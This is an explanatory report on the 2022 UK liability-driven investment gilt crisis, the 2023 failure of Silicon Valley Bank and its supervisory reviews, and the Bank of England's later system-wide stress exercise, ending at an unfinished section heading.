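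Many schemes were still deciding how much to pay in, and LDI managers expected the heaviest selling in the final week. On Monday 10 October, the yield on thirty-year index-linked gilts rose by about 0.6 percentage points. Cunliffe (2022) explained in a second letter, dated 18 October, that the Bank's auctions had not included these gilts. The Bank had never bought them and had to change its operations to start. That Monday, it doubled its daily limit to £10 billion, which raised the theoretical total to £90 billion, and made it easier for banks to borrow against corporate bonds so that they could lend to LDI funds. It began buying index-linked gilts on 11 October.

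The Bank stopped buying on 14 October, as planned. It had bought £19.3 billion of gilts, of which £12.1 billion were conventional and £7.2 billion index-linked. According to Breeden, LDI funds raised over £40 billion from their investors and sold over £30 billion of gilts while the Bank was buying. The fixed end date probably helped by giving pension schemes a reason to provide the money quickly. The Bank had sold everything it bought by 12 January 2023, a much cleaner exit than the Federal Reserve's after March 2020.

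Kerrin Rosenberg, head of the investment firm Cardano, said at the time that without the rescue about 90% of British pension funds would have run out of collateral and been "wiped out" (quoted in *UK pension sector exposes UK financial regulators*, a critical commentary from Durham University). "Wiped out" goes too far. Schemes in the failed funds would have lost their investment and their protection against a later fall in yields, but higher yields would also have made their pensions cheaper to provide. The danger to other people was more serious. Lenders use market interest rates to price mortgages, and Wilkins reports an estimate that they withdrew about 40% of their mortgage deals after the mini-budget.

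### How much of the fall came from forced selling?

Investors would have had good reason to sell gilts after the mini-budget even without LDI funds. In *Fire Sales of Safe Assets*, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) used data on nearly every trade in gilts, repo and related derivatives to separate the effect of this selling from that of the LDI funds' forced selling.

The study compared gilts of similar maturity, traded in the same hour, that differed mainly in how much of each LDI funds had held at the start of September. Bad news about government borrowing should affect two such gilts about equally, so if the one LDI funds held more of fell further, their selling was the likely reason. The funds held 43% of the most exposed third of gilts and 3% of the least exposed third.

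The prices of the two groups moved together before the mini-budget. By 27 September, the gilts that LDI funds held heavily were 6.87% cheaper than expected from the comparison. The gap closed when the Bank intervened, reopened to 7.77% by 11 October, and disappeared by the end of the month. This recovery makes it unlikely that LDI funds knew something about those gilts that others did not, because then the lower prices should have lasted.

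Pinter and his co-authors treat 6.87% as a lower bound, because LDI selling probably lowered the prices of the comparison gilts too. The gilts that LDI funds held most heavily fell by 23% within days, and those they held least fell by 6.3%. This 16.7-point difference overstates the effect of the selling, because LDI funds owned longer-dated gilts, which lose more value when yields rise for any reason.

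The paper attributes at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices to forced selling, based on what it calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation. For the heavily held gilts, the low estimate is about 30% of the fall and the high estimate is about 73%. Half is therefore a reasonable middle figure, but the data do not determine the exact share.

Pinter and his co-authors also looked at why other investors did not buy the cheap gilts sooner. Hedge funds had the means, since they had bet about £200 billion on falling gilt prices and were making large profits. But 44% of their purchases in the two weeks after the mini-budget came on the morning of 28 September, just before the Bank's announcement. The researchers suspect that some funds had been waiting for the lowest price, perhaps because they expected a rescue, though they call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

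The selling was also concentrated. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) studied the same trades and found that three firms made 70% of the LDI sector's gilt sales, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis*. Pension and LDI funds were the largest holders of long-dated index-linked gilts, so the usual buyers were selling.

### The Bank's assessment of November 2018

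Four years earlier, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report November 2018* (2018) assessed borrowing by 103 non-banks with about £1.8 trillion of assets. They were the largest British insurers and the pension funds, investment funds and hedge funds that used derivatives most.

The Bank asked whether these firms could meet margin calls on one kind of contract, privately traded interest rate derivatives. It assumed that interest rates rose instantly by 0.25, 0.5 or 1 percentage point at every maturity and in every currency. It then compared each firm's margin calls with the cash and government bonds available to meet them, after allowing for the fall in bond prices that the rate rise would cause.

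Most firms had enough to meet their margin calls. With a one-point rise, the others fell short by a total of £1.43 billion, or 9% of all the margin calls. The Bank considered this small because even if these firms raised it all by selling sterling corporate bonds, they would sell the equivalent of only 7% of a month's trading. It concluded that there currently appeared to be "no major systemic vulnerability arising from derivatives margin calls on non-banks".

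The Bank also said that this was a partial analysis. It had not counted repo lenders' demands for more collateral, and the data supervisors received were not good enough to measure the risks. LDI managers reported that they checked every day whether their clients had enough liquid assets to meet calls, but the Bank said it was unclear whether pension funds and insurers themselves paid enough attention to the risk of running short of cash. The Bank promised to improve monitoring with other supervisors and to consider further action if the risks proved systemic.

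### Where the assessment went wrong

A larger shock alone would not have revealed the problem, although the simplest explanation for why the test missed it is that the shock was too small. Cunliffe pointed out that the real rise was larger than one point, the maximum used in the Bank's test, in other tests and in the industry's own risk management. But the shortfall more than tripled between the half-point test and the one-point test. If another half point had tripled it again, it would still have been under £5 billion, a tenth of the sales that managers were warning of on 26 September.

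The Bank's choice of what to test mattered more. Wilkins says repo made up the largest part of the collateral calls in 2022, and that the 2018 exercise left out pooled funds. Yet the 2018 report shows that pension funds had more gilt repo borrowing outstanding than any other kind of non-bank, and describes how they used it for LDI. The Bank had identified the borrowing but had not tested what would happen if the lenders asked for more collateral.

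Another weak point was the Bank's view of how fast rates could rise. The Bank described its test as very conservative because it gave firms no time to react, for example by closing some of their positions. It argued that ten-year rates had not risen by a full percentage point in a day or a week since at least 1990, and that a rise that large within a month would be a one-in-a-thousand event. In 2022 a rise that large took three working days, far less than the week or two that pooled funds allowed their investors.

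The test also counted a scheme's assets as available as soon as it needed them. In September 2022 most schemes had the assets. Pinter and his co-authors estimate that, even at the height of the fire sale, LDI funds' debts were at most 15–20% of the combined balance sheet of the funds and the schemes. But someone still had to approve the transfer, sell assets and send the money. Pooled funds, where this was hardest, sold a larger share of their gilts than funds with a single investor. British life insurers had similar assets and long-term promises but kept their borrowing on their own balance sheets, and came under much less stress.

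Finally, the Bank allowed for the initial fall in gilt prices but assumed that firms could then sell gilts to meet margin calls without lowering prices further. Investors had made the same mistake about Treasuries before March 2020.

LDI funds' buffers against losses were already shrinking before the mini-budget. The funds' average leverage rose from 1.9 at the start of September to almost 2.4 just before the announcement, as gilt prices fell and the funds borrowed more. The Bank of England's test was based on positions from October 2017, so it could not have shown this rise.

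### Who was responsible for LDI?

No single authority supervised the whole arrangement. Cunliffe's letters divide the responsibilities like this:

| Part of the arrangement | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Pension schemes | The Pensions Regulator |
| LDI managers | Financial Conduct Authority |
| Banks that lent to LDI funds | Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England |
| LDI funds | Authorities in the countries where the funds were based, often the Central Bank of Ireland |

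Foreign authorities oversaw most of the liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. At a UK Parliament hearing on LDI with the Pensions Regulator and the Financial Conduct Authority, the chair left those authorities out when calling the Bank of England "the third leg of the stool".

Each authority could do its own job properly and still miss the danger. A pensions supervisor could be pleased that higher yields were improving schemes' finances, and a supervisor of the lending banks could be satisfied that the banks held gilts as security. Neither had a particular reason to ask how many funds would have to sell the same gilts in the same week. The FPC was responsible for asking that question, but it could not compel pension schemes, LDI funds or the Pensions Regulator to act.

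The Bank followed up its assessment by discussing the findings with the Pensions Regulator and helping it to survey pension schemes' use of leverage in 2019. After the dash for cash in March 2020, the Bank told the regulator how pension funds had coped and what this implied for their management of cash. But none of this led to a firm requirement for LDI funds before September 2022. In March 2023, the FPC recommended that the Pensions Regulator set minimum levels of resilience for the LDI funds that schemes could use. It also recommended giving the regulator a lasting remit to consider financial stability.

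### Did the Bank ignore a warning?

Critics say the Bank had been warned about LDI. The Independent's *History is repeating itself* reports that the retailer Next had considered LDI for its own pension scheme and rejected it as too risky. According to the newspaper, Next's treasurer wrote to the Bank in 2017 to warn of a looming "timebomb", and the Bank's own report highlighted the risk a year later. Next's chief executive, Lord Wolfson, said the company had told the Bank that LDI was destabilising.

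In his second letter, Cunliffe confirmed that Next had raised the matter with the Bank's agents, who gather information from businesses around the country. By his account, Next warned that higher interest rates could leave LDI funds short of cash and force them to sell a range of assets, which is close to what happened in the crisis. But he said the contact at Next had thought the risk relatively low. He also argued that the Bank did not regulate the schemes, the managers or the funds, that it had worked on the risk with their regulators, and that the rise in yields was far outside past experience.

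If Cunliffe's account of the conversation is right, the Bank had little reason to prioritise Next's concern, since even the person who raised it did not rate the risk highly. The 2018 report is a better basis for criticism. By then the Bank knew that pension funds borrowed heavily through repo, doubted that they paid enough attention to their need for cash, and knew that its data were inadequate. It did not know how much collateral lenders could demand after a large rise in yields, or how many days the funds would take to provide it.

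The Bank therefore did not ignore the warning, but it had four years to find out those two things. Breeden acknowledged in November 2022 that the Bank still had only a partial view of non-banks' leverage. Some of its data did not link what a firm borrowed to what it bought, and for firms operating in several countries the Bank saw only part of the portfolio. The Pensions Regulator could have asked schemes in its 2019 survey how long they took to pay, which did not require better trading data.

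## March 2023: the run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023. It was only the sixteenth-largest American bank, but Tarullo notes that it was the third-largest to fail in the country's history. Unlike the non-banks in the earlier episodes, SVB was supervised directly by the Federal Reserve, which had the power to restrict its business.

On 28 April, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own performance, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices of weaknesses that a bank must fix), about three times as many as similar banks.

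### Safe bonds and flighty deposits

SVB served technology and life-science start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. Start-ups raise money in large amounts, keep it in the bank and spend it over months or years. During the investment boom of 2020 and 2021, their deposits grew so quickly that SVB tripled in size. SVB put much of the new money into Treasuries and mortgage bonds backed by government agencies.

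The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review, reports that securities made up 55% of SVB's assets at the end of 2022, compared with an average of 25% at other large banks. It also reports that 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at those banks. Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor, so a start-up with $5 million in its account to pay its staff had $4.75 million uninsured.

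SVB's bonds carried almost no risk of default, but their value depended heavily on interest rates. Duration measures this sensitivity. A bond with a duration of 6.2 years, the average for SVB's largest portfolio, loses about 6.2% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. On $100 billion of bonds, slightly more than SVB held in that portfolio, this is a loss of about $6 billion. The sensitivity also increased as rates rose, because homeowners refinance less when new mortgages cost more, so mortgage bonds take longer to repay.

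The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts SVB's unrealised losses (on bonds it had not sold) at $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 and $17.7 billion a year later. Higher rates also reduced SVB's deposits. Venture capital investment fell sharply, so start-ups spent their savings without raising new funds, and many customers moved money into accounts that paid interest.

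SVB might have coped with either problem alone. A bank can wait for its bonds to be repaid if its depositors stay, or sell them to pay departing depositors if the bonds have kept their value. Together, the two problems gave depositors a reason to run, because the last to leave would bear the loss, as with the bond funds in March 2020. Suppose a bank owes depositors $92 and holds bonds that cost $100 but would now sell for $88. If depositors withdraw $44, the bank must sell half its bonds, leaving $44 of bonds to cover $48 of deposits. If they withdraw $80, only $8 of bonds is left to cover $12.

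### Why the accounts looked healthy

An American bank can classify a bond as "available for sale" and report it at its market price. If the bank intends to keep the bond until it is repaid, it can instead classify it as "held to maturity" and report it at roughly what it paid. The bank then discloses any fall in the bond's value in its financial statements, but does not subtract it from its reported equity. At the end of 2022, SVB classified 78% of its securities as held to maturity and had unrealised losses of $15.2 billion on them.

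The bank reported total equity of $15.5 billion, so subtracting those losses leaves almost nothing. *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a note from the Japanese banking group MUFG, uses a narrower measure, tangible common equity, which excludes preferred shares and assets such as goodwill. The bank's tangible common equity was $11.8 billion, so at market prices the ordinary shareholders' stake was worth about minus $3 billion. Neither calculation accounts for tax or the value of deposits that pay little interest.

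Holding a bond to maturity does not make the loss go away. Take a bank with $100 of bonds that pay 1.5% a year for another six years, when new bonds pay 4.5%. It could sell the old bonds for about $84.50 and take a loss of $15.50 at once. If it keeps them but has to pay depositors 4.5%, it loses $3 a year for six years, which is also worth about $15.50 today. Waiting helps only if depositors leave their money in the bank and accept low interest. The accounting category is based on the bank's plans for its bonds and does not reflect what depositors plan to do with their money, which SVB's survival depended on.

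Since 2019, the capital rules had allowed a bank of SVB's size to also ignore unrealised losses on its available-for-sale bonds when it calculated its regulatory capital. SVB's reported main capital ratio was 12%, above the 10% average for large banks.

The held-to-maturity label also made the bonds hard to sell. A bank that sells some of them generally has to report the whole portfolio at market prices, so SVB could not sell any part of its largest portfolio without putting the full $15 billion loss on its balance sheet.

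SVB was an extreme case of a common practice. Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery found that banks exposed to rising rates rarely sold their existing bonds and did not increase their hedges, which are contracts that gain value when the bonds lose it. Instead, the banks lowered their measured risk by moving their riskiest bonds into the held-to-maturity category. SVB also stopped publishing an unflattering measure of long-term interest rate risk. Bloomberg Law reports that SVB had disclosed the measure for ten years but left it out of its last annual report, issued two weeks before the failure.

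Anyone could still find the losses in SVB's financial statements. But 23 of the 24 share analysts who covered the bank rated it "buy" or "hold" on 1 March 2023, and its credit ratings had been stable for years.

### The run and the rescue

On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of its available-for-sale bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The same day another Californian bank, Silvergate, said it would close. SVB's depositors took the announcement as a sign of distress. Many of them were start-ups backed by the same few investors, and the alarm spread through these networks and on social media.

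On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of SVB's deposits. The bank told supervisors that it expected to lose over $100 billion more on Friday. The actual and expected withdrawals together came to about 85% of its deposits in two days. In 2008 Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $19 billion in 16 days.

SVB could not raise cash fast enough. Banks can borrow against bonds at the Federal Reserve's discount window, but SVB had pledged little collateral there, had not made a test transaction in 2022, and could not quickly move bonds it kept elsewhere. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review, better preparation would probably not have saved SVB but might have made its closure more orderly. California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday morning.

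Customers of other mid-sized banks now had reason to check how much of their money was uninsured. Signature Bank in New York failed that weekend, and First Republic, a San Francisco bank slightly larger than SVB, failed on 1 May.

On Sunday 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that they would protect all depositors at SVB and Signature, including the uninsured. The law allows this only when a failure would seriously threaten the economy or financial stability. Shareholders got no protection. The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against Treasuries and government-backed mortgage bonds, counting them at face value instead of market price. A bank could therefore borrow against its bonds as if they had lost no value, instead of selling them to pay depositors. The FDIC estimated that SVB's failure cost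 its insurance fund $16.1 billion.

### What supervisors had found by March 2023

| Date | What supervisors had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Deposits from venture capital and private equity firms could be volatile, and SVB had not formally addressed the risk | Issued a finding, but gave liquidity the top rating |
| Early 2021 | Serious weaknesses in information technology | Planned an enforcement agreement, then dropped it |
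| November 2021 | Basic flaws in SVB's plans for a shortage of cash | Issued six findings and postponed new ratings |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| June 2022 | Unrealised losses among the highest of any bank relative to capital | Named SVB in a special report and put it on a watch list |
| August 2022 | Management below the required standard | Downgraded SVB for the first time since at least 2017 and planned an enforcement agreement |
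| November 2022 | A model that predicted rising income when income was falling | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |
| February 2023 | Unrealised losses equal to 110% of capital the previous autumn | Briefed the Federal Reserve's Board |

The enforcement agreement was still a draft when SVB failed.

Supervisors took longest to act on interest rate risk, although SVB had been exceeding its own limit for long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noticed problems in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but raised them only as advice. The team considered a full examination of this risk for 2022, then postponed it until the third quarter of 2023 to concentrate on governance and liquidity. A lack of staff time doesn't explain the delay, since supervisors spent 24,719 hours on SVB in 2022, more than three times as many as in 2019.

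Two parts of the Federal Reserve seem to have looked at the same bonds and drawn different conclusions. In the June 2022 report, a surveillance team in Washington that compared banks across the country warned that banks like SVB might have to take large losses if depositors left and they had to sell bonds. Two months later, the examiners responsible for SVB wrote that its holdings of cash and bonds reduced the risks of its rapid growth, since nearly all the bonds were Treasuries or government-backed. That backing made default unlikely, but the danger was that SVB would have to sell the bonds at a loss.

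### Changing the model instead of the balance sheet

SVB twice responded to a bad result by changing its assumptions. The first change concerned economic value of equity, the present value of a bank's assets minus the present value of its deposits and other debts. SVB calculated how much this value would fall if interest rates rose. The estimated fall depends on how long the bank assumes its depositors will stay, because low-interest deposits that last for years are worth more to a bank when rates are high.

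For example, a bank might have $100 of assets with a duration of five years and $90 of deposits that it treats as having a duration of one year. If rates rise by one percentage point, the assets lose $5 in value, the estimated value of the deposits falls by $0.90, and the bank's $10 of equity falls by $4.10. If the bank instead assumes a deposit duration of three years, the estimated value of the deposits falls by $2.70 and equity falls by only $2.30. The new assumption cuts the estimated loss by almost half, although the bank's assets and deposits haven't changed.

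SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022, which temporarily brought the measure back within its limit. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the review, calls the change poorly supported, since SVB's deposits were new and rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner. Supervisors had heard about the plan in January but recorded no concern. Between March and July, SVB also removed its hedges against rising rates, because its managers had become more worried that falling rates would reduce its income.

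The second change concerned liquidity. From July 2022, SVB had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive the first 30 days of its own stress test. It failed at once, and at the end of August it was about $18 billion short over the 30-day horizon. A month later it was about $23 billion short over the 90-day horizon.

SVB and its supervisors called the 30-day gap "operational", reasoning that the bank had plenty of bonds and lacked only the arrangements to turn them into cash quickly. But the rule was meant to ensure that a bank could get cash quickly. According to the review, the shortfall violated the rule and should have led to an order to fix it immediately. In October, SVB adopted milder assumptions that cut its estimated 30-day cash needs by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to examine them in 2023.

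When they did, they doubted SVB's assumption that a large share of withdrawals would come only after the first month. In the worst case they considered, correcting this assumption would have added $27 billion of withdrawals within 30 days. In March, depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The corrected test would have shown that SVB needed more cash, but it would still have underestimated the run by a wide margin.

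Forcing SVB to raise that cash would have been risky, because its own attempt to repair its balance sheet set off the run. But the risk grew with SVB's bond losses, so an order would have been safer in November 2021, when examiners first found the flaws in its liquidity planning. Its deposits were growing then, and those losses were still small.

### Why supervisors were slow to act

The Federal Reserve groups banks by size for supervision, and in 2021 SVB moved up to the group with more than $100 billion of assets. Its old supervisory team had just rated it satisfactory overall and strong on liquidity. The new team found basic weaknesses within months, and members discussed a downgrade. They decided they needed more evidence to overturn ratings that were only four months old, so SVB kept those ratings until August 2022.

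The old ratings came from methods designed for smaller banks. Examiners planned their time with a scheduling model that, according to one official, the Federal Reserve had developed only for banks with less than $10 billion of assets. The recommended hours for 2020 were 2,880 on SVB's loans and 50 on its liquidity. A standard measure of stable funding excluded large fixed-term deposits and money from brokers but not large uninsured current accounts, so it counted SVB's deposits as dependable. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve gave priority to banks that lent to businesses such as restaurants and hotels. It classed SVB as low risk and cancelled five planned examinations while the bank was doubling in size.

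Responsibility was also divided between the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the staff of the Board in Washington. The San Francisco Fed supervised SVB and could change its ratings, but in practice it sought the Board staff's consent. Enforcement actions against a bank of SVB's size needed their approval. The agreement planned in August 2022 had taken more than seven months to draft when SVB failed.

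Examiners described weak risk management at SVB year after year, but treated its good financial results as a reason not to downgrade it. Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure in these years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them, though no written policy required this. Staff had dropped the 2021 agreement on information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

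The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its review that two studies after the 2008 crisis had found many of the same faults. For example, supervisors identified problems but did not insist that they be fixed quickly, and seeking consensus caused delays. Neither study got beyond a draft. The review suggests "pre-mortem" exercises, in which supervisors imagine how a particular bank could get into acute trouble. These exercises would suit a case like SVB's, where staff had spent years proving what had already gone wrong.

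### The same losses across the banking system

Rising rates reduced the market value of long-term bonds and fixed-rate loans at every bank that owned them. Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2023) estimated the total loss in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, which appeared within days of the failure. They took the bonds and loans that each bank had reported in early 2022, sorted by type and maturity. They then reduced the value of these assets in line with the fall in the prices of exchange-traded funds holding similar bonds over the following year.

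They found that American banks' assets were worth $2.2 trillion less than their accounts showed. The average bank had lost 10% of the value of its assets, and the worst-hit 5% of banks had lost 20% or more. These figures include loans, which banks also report without adjusting for interest rates. Losses on securities alone were $516 billion in the first quarter of 2023, according to *Banks’ Unrealized Losses on Securities Drop for Second Quarter in a Row*, a post on the financial blog Wolf Street.

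About a tenth of banks had larger unrecognised losses than SVB, and about a tenth had less capital. SVB stood out for its uninsured deposits, which only 1% of banks relied on more heavily. Jiang and colleagues also simulated a run on every bank at once and found that if half of all uninsured depositors withdrew their money, almost 190 banks would have too few assets left to repay their insured depositors.

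This is an estimate of vulnerability, not a forecast, and very few of those banks failed. It leaves out any gains on hedges and the value to banks of deposits that stay put at low interest. The government's rescue also made a general run much less likely. But the researchers used public data and simple arithmetic, so a macroprudential body could have made the same calculation at any time in 2022.

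The main scenarios in the official stress tests for 2022 and 2023 described deep recessions in which short-term rates stayed near zero or fell back to it, and long-term rates fell too. SVB's portfolio would have looked like protection in such a recession. The tests also followed the capital rules, under which losses on held-to-maturity bonds did not count. The scenarios reflected officials' worries, and the Federal Reserve's internal risk report for 2021 also dealt more with the dangers of low rates.

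SVB had not yet taken an official stress test. A 2018 law had raised the threshold for automatically applying the stricter post-2008 rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply them to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed chose lighter rules for the smaller banks in that range, with long transition periods. SVB joined this group in June 2021, and its first supervisory stress test was due in 2024. An earlier test with the same scenarios would probably have revealed little of its losses.

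Supervisors also gave SVB less attention because they classed it as less important to the system. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, a further chapter of the review, reports that SVB was in the lowest category used to allocate examiners to large banks. In August 2022 a management group discussed unrealised losses, but only at banks covered by an examination that SVB was too small for. Seven months later, the government treated SVB's failure as a threat to the whole system.

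The surveillance staff identified rising rates, falling bond prices and pressure on deposits, and told senior officials. They did not consider a very fast run, or runs on uninsured deposits at many banks. They briefed the Board of Governors on 14 February 2023, using SVB as an example, and proposed next steps that included staff training and an information session for the industry. Officials thus knew roughly how large the weakness was and which banks had it, but did not treat it as urgent.

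### Rules, supervisors or managers?

SVB's managers made serious mistakes. The bank based executives' bonuses on short-term profits and the return on its shares, with almost no regard for risk. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and it paid cash bonuses to several executives and other staff on the day it failed. But supervision exists because some banks will have bad managers, so these mistakes do not settle how much blame belongs to the Federal Reserve or to the loosening of its rules.

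Barr's review partly blames the loosening of the rules for SVB's failure. Under the rules in force before 2019, SVB would have had to hold more cash and easily sold bonds. It would have fallen about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. It would also have had to subtract $1.9 billion of losses from its regulatory capital. The change in size thresholds postponed closer supervision by at least three years. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* acknowledges that tougher rules might not have prevented the failure.

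The delay in supervision probably mattered most. A specialist team that arrived in 2018 would have found the weaknesses when SVB was a quarter of its final size. The old capital rules would have revealed only a small part of the losses, because they also excluded losses on held-to-maturity bonds. Breaching a second liquidity rule might have forced supervisors to act, but they had already explained away SVB's breach of the first.

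The law firm Davis Polk (2023) argues that the inspector general's account contradicts Barr's on an important point. According to the firm, the inspector general does not blame a less assertive culture under Randal Quarles, the previous vice chair for supervision, and blames the looser rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets. Senators who want stricter rules cite the inspector general's report as proof that deregulation was a key cause.

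Davis Polk is closer to the text but goes slightly too far. The Federal Reserve's inspector general lists the looser rules as one of four reasons why supervision did not keep up with SVB's growth, along with the pandemic, too few staff and too little experience with large banks. But the inspector general also attributes the poor handover between teams in 2021 partly to officials not wanting to seem to apply large-bank standards too early. That reluctance continued after SVB had passed $100 billion in assets.

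Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, made a different complaint in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023). He said that SVB's examiners had been assertive about the wrong things, issuing many findings about procedures without ranking them by importance, while failing to enforce liquidity rules that they knew SVB was breaking. The institute has an interest in fewer findings, but the record supports much of this criticism, and a bank's board cannot tell from an unranked list of 31 problems which one could destroy the bank.

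*A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that the Federal Reserve passed over inflation and its own rapid rate rises. These were the shock that exposed SVB, but they hit all banks and most survived, so they do not explain why SVB was so vulnerable.

Tarullo observes that the supervisory failures lasted for years under leaders appointed by both parties. He expects lighter supervision and staff cuts to make such failures more likely, but argues that they also occur under officials who favour strict supervision. He also warns that the purpose of supervision is so vague that almost any bank failure can be blamed on it. The evidence of supervisory failure is stronger for SVB than for most banks, because its supervisors knew of a breach of a specific rule and left it uncorrected.

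On this evidence, the Federal Reserve's failure to act on known problems explains more of the bank's collapse than the change in rules does. By the end of 2021, the Fed had a specialist team, six liquidity findings and the legal power to do more. The looser rules had delayed it before then, and the mood that came with them probably made staff more hesitant afterwards.

### The review commissioned in 2026

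The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains that staff completed the first review in under seven weeks, with the benefit of hindsight, and did not examine events after 8 March. The review also left out the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability, so it does not show what the officials responsible for the whole system had thought about banks like SVB.

Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, has commissioned a new review from an outside firm, Starling. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, quotes her calling the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management". The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, a short public notice, says the review aims to identify shortcomings in supervision, not to assign blame.

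In June 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Bowman to cancel the review. They objected that Bowman had voted for the 2019 rules and that Quarles, who designed them, had chaired a report on supervision that Starling published in April. In July, Warren asked the inspector general to investigate how the Federal Reserve had chosen the firm and whether a fourth official review was a waste of money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the third in 2024.

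The conflict of interest is a good reason to read Starling's conclusions carefully, though it does not show that they will be wrong. Barr's review had a similar problem, since he was judging his predecessor's policies. The inspector general had less at stake than Starling or Barr.

Starling had not finished its report by mid-July 2026. Warren's letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites a press report that the Federal Reserve had extended the firm's contract from July to October. Starling had then asked for another extension, to January 2027, partly because it had struggled to speak to former officials. It also wanted the Federal Reserve to help with its legal costs if Congress questioned the firm about its report.

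## Changes to monitoring since 2020 and the market shocks that tested them

The reviews of SVB examined one bank after it had failed. In June 2023 the Bank of England began a system-wide exercise, a stress test in which many kinds of firm say how they would react to the same bad scenario, so that officials can estimate the combined effect. Governments also changed their rules on data, buffers and rescues after the four episodes, although the United States has since delayed or dropped some of its changes. Markets have come under strain at least four times since mid-2024, which gives some evidence of how much the changes have helped.

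### How the Bank of England ran its exercise

About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. When it published the results in November, the Bank of England (2024) estimated that these firms accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts and over 90% of the leveraged LDI market. In its 2018 assessment, the Bank asked only whether firms could meet margin calls on one kind of derivative. This time it also asked what they would sell, whom they would ask for loans, and whether the banks would lend.

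In the scenario, a sudden geopolitical crisis hits global markets for ten working days. Gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022. The extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, about as much as in March 2020. A mid-sized hedge fund defaults, and sovereign wealth funds announce that they will hold fewer government bonds.

In the first round, the firms received daily figures for around 40 market prices and indicators. The non-banks worked out their losses and margin calls day by day and explained what they would do. The banks said how much they would lend and how many bonds they would buy from clients. The Bank then added up the answers, scaled them up to allow for firms that had not taken part, and compared the two sides of each relationship. For example, it could compare how much a fund expected to borrow with how much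 its banks said they would lend.

Before the second round, officials met the firms and described two problems in their combined answers: too many sellers of corporate bonds and too little repo lending. The officials then made the scenario worse to reflect these problems, with lower corporate bond prices, tighter repo terms and more expensive hedging, and the firms said how they would change their plans. The American bank stress tests leave out such second-round effects.

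### What the combined answers revealed

The non-banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, almost all of them on pension schemes, LDI funds and insurers. They met most of these by posting bonds as collateral instead of raising cash. The first wave of calls therefore caused few sales, and the trouble came from what firms planned to do next.

More than half of the fund managers considered extra repo borrowing a way to meet urgent needs for cash, but for over a third of these managers, every bank in the exercise would have refused at least one of their funds. The banks would have refused because a hedge fund had just defaulted and they did not want to lend more to clients who might be next. They did not lack money, and planned to draw £20 billion from the Bank of England's lending facilities. The Bank describes such refusals as individually prudent behaviour that makes conditions worse for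 everyone. A fund could not have discovered from its own records that banks would refuse it, and a bank had no reason to know that its clients were relying on it.

Pension schemes, LDI funds, insurers, bond funds and banks wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of sterling corporate bonds, in a market where investors normally trade about £1 billion a day. The banks' trading desks were willing to hold about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. There were no buyers for about £3 billion of the sell orders. When the Bank lowered prices in the second round, about £2 billion still went unsold, because most sellers needed cash or wanted to cut their risk at almost any price. Investors who might have bought cheap bonds said they would need weeks or months to study the market, get approval and find the money.

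Some of these sales resulted from the reforms that followed the LDI crisis. LDI funds must now hold larger buffers, and after the shock they would have asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild them. The schemes would have raised part of this by selling corporate bonds. The new rule therefore protects the gilt market partly by moving selling pressure to the corporate bond market, and a regulator that checked only the LDI funds' buffers would have missed this.

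Gilts did much better than in 2022. Non-banks sold £4.7 billion, compared with about £38 billion in the first three weeks of the LDI crisis. But these sales used up 70% of what the banks were willing to hold before charging more to trade. Another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

Firms also overestimated their margin calls. Clearing house members' median estimate of the extra initial margin they would owe was nine times the clearing house's own figure. The members had assumed that margins would rise as much as in recent crises, but the clearing houses' models already included those crises, which left less need to raise margins again. Overestimating was the safer error this time, but in a crisis unlike the recent ones, the same assumption could lead firms to expect too little.

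### Results that went out of date within a year

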